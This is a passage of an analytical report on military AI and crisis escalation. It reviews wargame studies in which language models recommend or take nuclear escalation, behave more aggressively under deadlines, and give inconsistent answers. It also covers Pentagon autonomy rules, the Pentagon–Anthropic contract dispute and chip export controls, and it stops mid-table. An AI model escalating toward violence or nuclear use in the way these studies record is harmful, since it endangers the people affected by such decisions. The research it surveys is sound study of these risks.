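- The system that asks an aircraft to identify itself was failing, and the sailors on duty didn't know.
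- The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft kept dropping out.
- A helicopter landing had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar plane overhead had problems of its own.
- The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had no part in planning the raid on Yemen the day before.
- Sailors ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

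A person made the decision to fire, and the investigators blamed the commanding officer, who had "low situational awareness" and whose team couldn't help him regain awareness. The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, automates much of the tracking of aircraft and control of weapons, but nothing in The War Zone's account suggests that it fired by itself or that AI was involved. Automation contributed by failing to provide information the crew relied on. The identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and the navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis.

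Supporters of automation could correctly argue that working software would have recognised the jets at once, whatever the state of the crew. But a system set to fire at anything unidentified would probably have shot at them too, because it would have been missing the same data as the crew. Keeping a person in charge didn't help much when that person saw the same faulty picture and had very little time.

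People can also misread good data. In July 1988 USS Vincennes, a cruiser of the same class, shot down an Iranian airliner during a fight with Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. Its computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

The Gettysburg's mistake led to an investigation because the jet was American. If an American ship made the same mistake with a Chinese jet near Taiwan, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether to believe an apology. CNAS (2024) is concerned about similar incidents with uncrewed systems, whose algorithms can be brittle, meaning they work well in familiar conditions but fail badly in others.

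### The first experiments with language models

Most of the evidence on advisory software comes from games in which language models play national leaders. The earliest experiments used models now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical value.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single model play all eight invented nations in each game, which lasted 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from negotiating trade deals to launching a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 games.

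The researchers scored each action by severity. A step towards peace counted −2, an ordinary act 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation's daily score was the sum of its actions' scores, so it took 30 steps towards peace to offset one nuclear escalation.

No model's escalation score fell significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 after a neutral start. All the models built up their armed forces, and some games had sudden jumps in escalation that the researchers couldn't predict. But most increases from the first day to the last were not statistically significant, and results varied widely between models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about one in 500 actions.

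The alarming figures came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. Militaries are unlikely to ask such a model for advice, but the result is a warning to any military that removes a model's safety training to stop it from refusing military questions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares human and AI responses to the same crisis, which most of this research does not do. The study gave the crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o playing simulated teams. The final comparison used 80 simulated games for each model.

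In the game, small Chinese militia vessels face an American carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommend when American forces may fire and how far they should rely on a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and kills Chinese militia members, and the teams plan their response. They can choose from 21 actions across the two moves, none of them nuclear.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 options about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. This result was more mixed than later summaries sometimes suggest when they describe the models as much more aggressive than people. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. After the misfire, 65 per cent of the expert teams that had begun with restraint took aggressive action, compared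 with between 73 and 86 per cent for the models.

Two details are more worrying than the averages. Adding the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. And the models' choices didn't change significantly when the researchers described every team member as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed, so a leader who wanted to hear a real argument would have got very little from them.

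### Can better instructions calm a model down?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued that the earlier warnings were premature. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game from a neutral start, using Mistral 7B, a small model that should have been hard to restrain because it had little safety training. They then changed either its instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, and ran each version ten times.

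| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| About 50 words of advice on escalation | 8 per cent lower |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 28 per cent lower |
| Almost no randomness | 48 per cent lower |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 57 per cent lower |

The last of these changes also eliminated nuclear strikes, though they had been rare. Scores still rose over the 14 days in every version, but ended about 40 per cent lower with the de-escalation instruction or with almost no randomness than with no change.

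The experiment shows that an officer with no technical training can change a model's advice a great deal, so a careless or belligerent officer could push it toward escalation. The score measures only restraint, and a nation that surrendered on the first day would score very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether nations achieved their goals. That omission matters because a military won't keep using a model that advises restraint for long if following the advice loses wars.

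### Nuclear crises between newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each one a number up to 1,000 for the analysis, but the models were given only descriptions in words. The game had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more forceful one, and only that player would be told it was an accident.

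At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 per cent of games. The table gives the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 (one game, by choice) |
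| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 (two games, both by accident) |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars by escalating the action it had chosen. In one case it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other, nuclear strikes limited to military targets. These cases show that accidents do more harm when a player is already near the top of the escalation ladder, but they aren't evidence that GPT-5.2 would choose all-out war.

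Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Still, a staff that tested a model only in games without a deadline could be badly misled about how it behaves with one.

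In Payne's games, nuclear threats usually failed to deter the opponent. It backed down only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear move, which could be as mild as an alert, and 18 per cent of the time after actual nuclear use or something more severe. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. Superiority didn't help much by itself. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal and still lost, because its opponents had learned that it wouldn't use those weapons.

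### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, uses single questions instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they described the situation. They put every version to each of eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

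In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Z.ai's GLM. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

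The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased the nuclear share by at most 8 percentage points. The difference between countries isn't necessarily bias, since real countries have different nuclear policies. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

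The most useful result for a military staff is how often the models changed their answers. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, an officer who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who already favours a threat can therefore keep asking until the model recommends one.

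However, a model that answers consistently isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

### Why the experiments disagree

Both 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games, but recommended using them in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues.

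Part of the gap arises because each game gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 30 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 45 per cent of games would include nuclear use, well short of Payne's 95 per cent. The games themselves must therefore also push models towards escalation. They have winners and losers, the stakes are imaginary, and escalation by one side encourages the other to escalate.

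An experiment described in War on the Rocks suggests that escalation depends on the goals players receive. In the first two rounds, language models set their own agendas and kept choosing ways out of the crisis. In the third, the researchers told one side to resolve a long-standing dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons. This weakens any claim that language models are naturally warlike, but it is still a concern for military use because a government might give its planners a very similar goal.

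Some researchers attribute models' tendency to escalate to their training data. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie suggest that this data contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down, and Rivera and colleagues had a similar idea. It's a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it properly, and it doesn't explain why the same model can act cautiously in one game and aggressively in another.

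Human players can also escalate to nuclear war in wargames. Proud Prophet, a secret American wargame in 1983 that involved senior officials, ended in a full nuclear exchange. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human players, so their figures can't show that models are more dangerous than the people they would advise. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with human players, but the models they used are now outdated. Even the models in the 2026 experiments have newer versions, which may be better or worse.

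### Do armed forces use models this way?

None of these experiments reproduces how a headquarters uses a language model. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let one make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of those decisions. Elbaum and Panter describe a more likely use, in which an officer gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer would probably get several options, discard some, and rewrite the rest before a general saw them.

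Two recent projects are closer to that. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes a wargame that paired six human players with AI agents of different temperaments, and reports early signs that such agents can help intelligence officers. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis lasting about 24 hours. The attachés and outside experts on Russia then judged whether its behaviour was plausible. Their judgement is a better check on realism than a score, although experts can also be wrong about how Russia would act.

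An AI adviser can affect a crisis by changing what people decide. The right experiment to test this would give a model's advice to a random half of a large group of experienced officers during a crisis game, then compare how often each half escalated. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games from early 2023 with a similar random design, in which experienced players faced a rival whose use of AI was uncertain. However, those games tested fear of the other side's AI rather than reliance on one's own.

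Until someone runs that experiment, the games support only the conclusion that a model's advice in a crisis depends heavily on which model it is, what goal it has and how someone phrases the question, and that the advice can change even when nothing else does. This is a good reason to test the exact system that a headquarters uses, with its real instructions and documents. The games don't establish that AI advice will usually favour war, and Payne's 95 per cent figure doesn't measure the chance that AI would start a nuclear war.

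### The case that AI could slow a crisis down

Faster staff work can give leaders more time. Suppose Chinese coastguard ships will reach a disputed line in 60 minutes. If the American staff needs 40 minutes to prepare options, leaders have 20 minutes to discuss them. If software cuts the preparation to 10 minutes, they have 50 minutes.

But a commander could use the same software to reply after 15 minutes instead. Beijing would then see only that Washington was reacting faster, and might speed up its own decisions in case the next reply came even sooner. The software helps only if leaders use the time it saves to think. An exercise can test this by measuring how long leaders spend on a decision before and after they get the software. If the whole process gets shorter but their discussion doesn't get longer, the software has only sped up the crisis.

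AI might also help leaders see where a crisis is heading. Lamparth and colleagues, despite their warnings, note that models could let states test far more scenarios than human wargames can, including ways to avoid inadvertent escalation. In one of Payne's games, Claude correctly identified that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it identified the same kind of spiral and then launched a large nuclear campaign. Even in a case like that, the model could be useful if leaders read its explanation of the danger and ignored its recommendation to escalate.

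The explanations are least reliable when leaders would most need them. Claude usually predicted its opponents well in games without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won.

A good warning also doesn't help if leaders don't want to hear it. The policymakers who dismissed the suggestion that China might enter the Korean War could have dismissed a model's warning too. A model can repeat a warning more often and in more detail than a junior official can, but its warning may also be easier to ignore, because a leader can dismiss it as a software error.

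The case for AI as an adviser seems stronger than the case for machines that fire by themselves, because a person can reject bad advice. But the person needs enough time and confidence to do so, and automation bias makes people less willing and less able to check the advice.

### How a smaller war could draw in great powers

The United States and China might also reach a crisis through somebody else's war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that research on AI and war has neglected this route. The paper defines non-great-power conflict as any war that isn't directly between great powers, including civil wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

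Their model of direct escalation multiplies four things:

risk = number of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that put the powers under pressure to escalate × share of those that nobody calms down

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four such wars start each year, 10 per cent draw in great powers on opposite sides, 10 per cent of those produce serious pressure to escalate, and diplomacy fails in 5 per cent of those cases. The yearly risk is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.002, or about one great-power war in 500 years. If AI raises both 10 per cent figures to 15 per cent and doubles the failure rate of diplomacy to 10 per cent, the risk rises to 0.009, or about one in 110 years. These modest changes at each step make the risk more than four times as large. If AI instead helped diplomats halve their failures and changed nothing else, the risk would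 fall to one in 1,000 years.

Kempkey and colleagues don't put numbers on these steps. They judge it somewhat likely that AI will make direct escalation from smaller wars more probable, but they stress that they aren't claiming how large the increase would be. They also don't estimate the risk of a war that begins between great powers, so they can't show how the two risks compare.

Their best argument is that three things helped the superpowers avoid war with each other in the Cold War: governments usually had hours to decide, they talked to each other, and they could pretend not to know things. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. Washington knew but kept quiet because the public might have demanded retaliation against Moscow. Keeping that secret would be harder today, because a private firm with satellite images and AI could identify the foreign aircraft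 and publish the evidence within a day, as Chinese firms did with American positions during the Iran war.

Autonomous weapons could also make it harder for a great power to distance itself from an ally's attack. A great power can often claim that a smaller ally acted on its own, and its rival may find it convenient to agree. But if the ally's drones run on software that the great power supplied and still updates, the rival has more reason to hold the great power responsible for what they hit.

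Smaller wars can also do harm more slowly. They let armies test military AI, and Kempkey and colleagues say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. A rival that sees the results may speed up its own programmes. Such wars also spread false images and claims, which makes it harder for governments to trust each other's messages in the next crisis.

The Iran war gives this argument some support, since a war against a much weaker state nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship. It also supports the view that such dangers are manageable, because officers found the error and called off the boarding. A similar mistake would be much harder to stop if the first contact were between American and Chinese drones that could fire without human approval.

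## Judging the limits that governments and companies put on military AI

Whether an American drone near Taiwan may fire without human approval depends on rules as well as software. A usage restriction is a limit on what a military may use AI for, set by law, military policy or a supplier's contract. Five questions help to judge one:

1. Which function does it cover? A rule about weapons that fire by themselves does nothing about a chatbot that writes intelligence reports.
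2. Whom does it bind? Pentagon policy doesn't bind the CIA or Taiwan's armed forces, let alone China's.
3. Who enforces it, and would they know if someone broke it?
4. What does it cost in speed or capability?
5. Which path to war does it block?

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It mainly requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers have to test the weapons against an enemy who takes realistic countermeasures. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended has to stop or get more instructions.

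The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon recognises three levels of autonomy. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target, which is roughly what "human in the loop" means. An operator-supervised weapon chooses targets itself while a person watches and can stop it ("human on the loop"). A fully autonomous weapon chooses targets without needing a person to supervise it. The directive allows all three. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

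The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires new approvals. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that nobody has defined the "appropriate" level of human judgement the directive calls for, or said who decides what it is. It also notes that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which signals a legal duty, with "will". A Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide.

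The exemptions matter more in a crisis near Taiwan. Operator-supervised weapons need no senior review if they defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. That exemption is sensible, but similar ones cover autonomous jammers and supervised weapons that protect drones from other machines. In the earlier example of two drone patrols, the exemptions could cover both the jamming and the firing by the American drones, so senior officials might never have reviewed the software behind either. An operator would still have to supervise the shooting, but one person watching dozens of drones might not stop it in time.

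The directive also excludes cyberweapons and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it seems not to cover Maven's target recommendations or the chatbot that nearly caused the boarding of a Chinese ship.

### Nuclear decisions

American policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order to the warnings that lead up to it. In its defence act for 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

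These are broad statements of policy, which officials can interpret narrowly. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with firmer rules. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that, for conventional forces, the draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate judgement. It doesn't define the phrase either.

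Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches weakens US deterrence very little. US missile submarines can survive an attack and retaliate hours or days later, so launching a few minutes faster would add almost nothing to the threat. The same rule would weaken deterrence much more for a state that doubted it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

### The push for speed

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, by contrast, favors fewer limits. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told its staff that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". New AI models should reach the troops within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive requirements that aren't in a statute. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every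 contract for AI services.

Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. There is no public sign that it has, and the Arms Control Association still treated the directive as established policy in June. But the possibility of a waiver gives the Senate bill a practical purpose, because the board could not waive a testing rule that Congress had made law.

The 30-day target also leaves less time for testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a certain kind of error less than once in 1,000 tries, testers need about 3,000 tries without that error. If they can properly check only 50 answers a day, that takes 60 days, twice the time allowed. They could hire more testers, accept a looser standard or hope that the new model resembles the old one. Staff under orders to measure their own speed will be tempted to choose one of the last two options.

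### Chinese and Russian rules

China has published no equivalent of directive 3000.09. The clearest statement of what it would ban is a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The paper listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns to go beyond what people expect of it. Most readers assume a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. On that reading, the ban would cover almost nothing, because adding an off switch would be enough to make a weapon acceptable.

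Chinese experts have been more concrete in unofficial talks with Americans about a shared glossary, where they have begun to define "meaningful human control", a term missing from the American side's vocabulary (Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025)). However, a scholar's definition doesn't bind the PLA.

Practice may differ less than the documents do. CNAS (2022) reported that both countries still required human decisions in nuclear command but not in shipboard defences. Russia has argued at the United Nations that existing international law is enough, and its nuclear-armed Poseidon drone would be hard to reconcile with a strict rule on human control after launch.

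No outside body restrains Chinese or Russian military AI, and Brookings (2020) found militaries unwilling to accept serious constraints that might deny them a future advantage. Their commanders may still limit what they let machines do. The Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling the army, and a weapon that could start a war without orders from Beijing would threaten that control.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

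The best-known restriction of 2026 came from a supplier, Anthropic. Its limits were narrower than the publicity suggested, according to undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

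In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that offers AI to its three million personnel, and demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Officials told the New York Times, in the article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Anthropic had at first presented 25 pages of restrictions. The company eventually dropped all of them except the two prohibitions.

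The Pentagon mainly argued that a government, not its suppliers, should decide how to fight. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use the missiles it makes. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception, which would be little help with a missile in the air. Michael also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the more modest point that a military faces uncertainty whenever a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

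Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions, but said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he might declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary could sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats were contradictory because they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced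 that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Hegseth used two laws, and the courts have split over them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the measures had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic had also shown that it could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

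The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, having sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

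Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Pentagon officials say that nearly all the military systems that once ran Claude Gov now use other models.

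The appeals court's worry and Lin's findings can both be right. A model might refuse a request because of how its maker trained it, even if the maker no longer has access to it. For example, in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Testers can look for such refusals before deployment, and would have to do so with any company's model.

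A contract clause, by contrast, gives the supplier grounds to complain about a breach it discovers, but no way to switch anything off. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military used Claude, so it might not have discovered a breach. The clause was therefore unlikely to endanger an operation, but also unlikely to stop a Pentagon determined to break it.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon planned to put Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on both classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*), and it has fielded Google's Gemini. Contracts written under the January strategy should allow any lawful use. Outsiders have seen too little of the terms to be sure what else they contain.

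OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Amodei had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his criticism is weak evidence about whether the layer works. In principle, a limit is easier to enforce with software that checks requests than with a contract clause, since the software can block a forbidden use as it happens. But it could also block a legitimate request by mistake, so the appeals court's fear of a sudden failure applies better to a software filter than to the contract terms Anthropic wanted.

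Anthropic's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief in a personal capacity, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. But if the military can buy a similar model without the limits, one company's refusal changes which model the military uses and leaves the risk of escalation about the same, unless the replacement is less reliable.

### Do limits make the response too slow?

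Critics say restrictions slow a country's forces while its rivals accept no such limits. Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control (CNAS, 2021). A force that waited for human approval would lose such a war.

Missile defence is already that fast, and American rules let software handle it. Sinking an invasion fleet is slower. Suppose software takes one minute to find a ship, an officer takes five to approve the attack, and the missile flies for 20. Removing the officer cuts the total from 26 minutes to 21, which hardly matters against ships that need several hours to cross the strait. Approving attacks on 400 ships would take one officer 33 hours, but 20 officers could do it in an hour and 40 minutes, so in this case the military can keep up by training more people.

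Jamming is a harder problem for supporters of limits. A drone that needs human approval for each strike can't attack once the enemy cuts its radio link. If Chinese jamming cut off half the American drones, a strict approval rule would keep that half from attacking when they were most needed. Commanders can avoid this by approving an area, a period and a type of target before launch, which the directive permits. But they then have to decide with less information, and a coastguard ship or a ferry might enter the area after the drones are launched.

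Whether a limit weakens deterrence depends on how close the attacker is to its break-even point. In the earlier example, an AI lead cut the attacker's estimated chance of success from 0.50 to 0.35, below the 0.375 the attacker needed to go ahead. If a restriction gave up a tenth of that reduction, the estimate would rise to 0.365 and the attacker would still hold back. If it gave up a fifth, the estimate would rise to 0.38 and the attacker would go ahead.

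A critic therefore needs to identify an attack that Beijing would consider worthwhile because of the rule. Hegseth's strategy asserts that speed wins but gives no such example. It also ignores how the PLA might respond. If Washington drops its limits and Beijing does the same, the United States gains no speed advantage, and both sides have more software that can fire by mistake.

### Do limits leave most of the advantage intact?

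The Iran war supports the view that they do. American forces got through their targets very quickly even though, according to their commander, people made the final decisions. AI saved most of its time in analysis and recommendation, which neither the directive nor Anthropic's two prohibitions ruled out. (Many of those targets were buildings, chosen in advance, so the war is less useful evidence about hunting ships.)

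By contrast, the dispute over the limits did harm the Pentagon, which gave up a model that its own secretary admired. A former official said that barring the NSA from Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon could reply that it was better to learn in 2026 that a supplier might refuse than to learn it in the middle of a war over Taiwan. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but a weaker reason to ban one of the best.

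Supporters also argue that limits make forces more reliable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. A good testing rule could therefore lead commanders to use AI more. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and testing in such conditions would find some of those faults. The supporters' argument is plausible, but there doesn't seem to be any study comparing similar units with and without such rules. It also applies more to testing than to bans, because a ban on one function avoids that function's errors without improving anything else.

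The made-up figures from the start show how the two effects could balance. In that example, an AI advantage cut the ten-year risk of a planned attack from 4 to 2 per cent but raised the risk of an unplanned war from 1 to 4 per cent, for a total of about 6 per cent. Suppose a restriction loses a fifth of the deterrent gain, so that the risk of a planned attack rises to 2.4 per cent. If it also cuts the risk of an unplanned war to 3 per cent, the total falls to 5.4 per cent. If it cuts that risk only to 3.8 per cent, the total rises to 6.2 per cent.

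Stokes (2025) sees a longer-term benefit, because rules written now could shape how armed forces use AI for decades. That would help if China adopted similar rules, but the United States would first have to follow the rules itself.

### Rules meant to preserve a lead

Export controls on chips and models restrict what a rival can get, but not how the exporting country's own forces use AI. Supporters hope the controls will make that country's advantage last longer.

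American controls have not been steady enough to test that well. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of the last AI chips it could offer in China, then allowed the sales in July in return for a share of the revenue. It also revoked a Biden-era rule that limited sales of the most powerful chips outside a group of close allies. Without a replacement rule, some American companies concluded that they could sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating abroad. In June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons*). Foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had built Mythos, lost access to it for two weeks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called the policy "incoherent".

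Consistent controls could matter a lot. Suppose China is six months behind the United States. If it makes 0.8 months of progress for every month of American progress, it will be almost 11 months behind after two years. If it makes 1.1 months of progress instead, it will be less than four months behind. Moonshot's warning that tighter controls could double the time between its releases suggests that controls do slow Chinese developers.

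But controls can also make the future look worse to Beijing, and in the attacker's formula that makes war more attractive. If they lower the value V of not attacking by some amount d, they have to lower the attacker's chance of success by at least

d / (G + L)

to leave the incentive to attack no stronger than before. With the usual figures of G = 100 and L = 60, a control that makes waiting 10 points worse has to cut China's estimated chance of success by 10/160, or about six percentage points. Slowing a Chinese chatbot company might not do that.

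In the best-known precedent for restricting China's access to chips, the United States cut off oil to Japan in the summer of 1941. Japan depended on American oil, and its navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders believed they had to fight soon or not at all, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Losing access to chips creates less urgency, because chips keep working after the supply stops, and China makes some of its own, rents others abroad and smuggles in more. Western controls on computer exports to the Soviet Union lasted four decades without causing a war.

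China has so far responded to Washington's chip controls by trying to do without American technology. A Belfer Center report quotes Xi Jinping's call for "complete self-reliance" in AI. The controls aren't the only source of China's fear of falling behind, since a Chinese white paper was already warning of a "growing technological generation gap" in 2019, three years before Washington's broad restrictions on AI chips. The former American official Evan Medeiros told the New York Times that Chinese officials recognise the gap and seem more willing to talk about AI than about nuclear arms. This willingness to talk looks more like bargaining than preparation for a preventive war.

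Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger, because if China can't buy their most advanced chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories. Controls probably do more to prolong an American lead in computing than to provoke an attack, but a sudden, total cut-off during a crisis over Taiwan would be much more like the oil embargo.

### Five rules compared

These are judgements for the United States and China, and the size of each effect is uncertain.

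| Rule | Likely effect on deterrence | Likely effect on accidental escalation |
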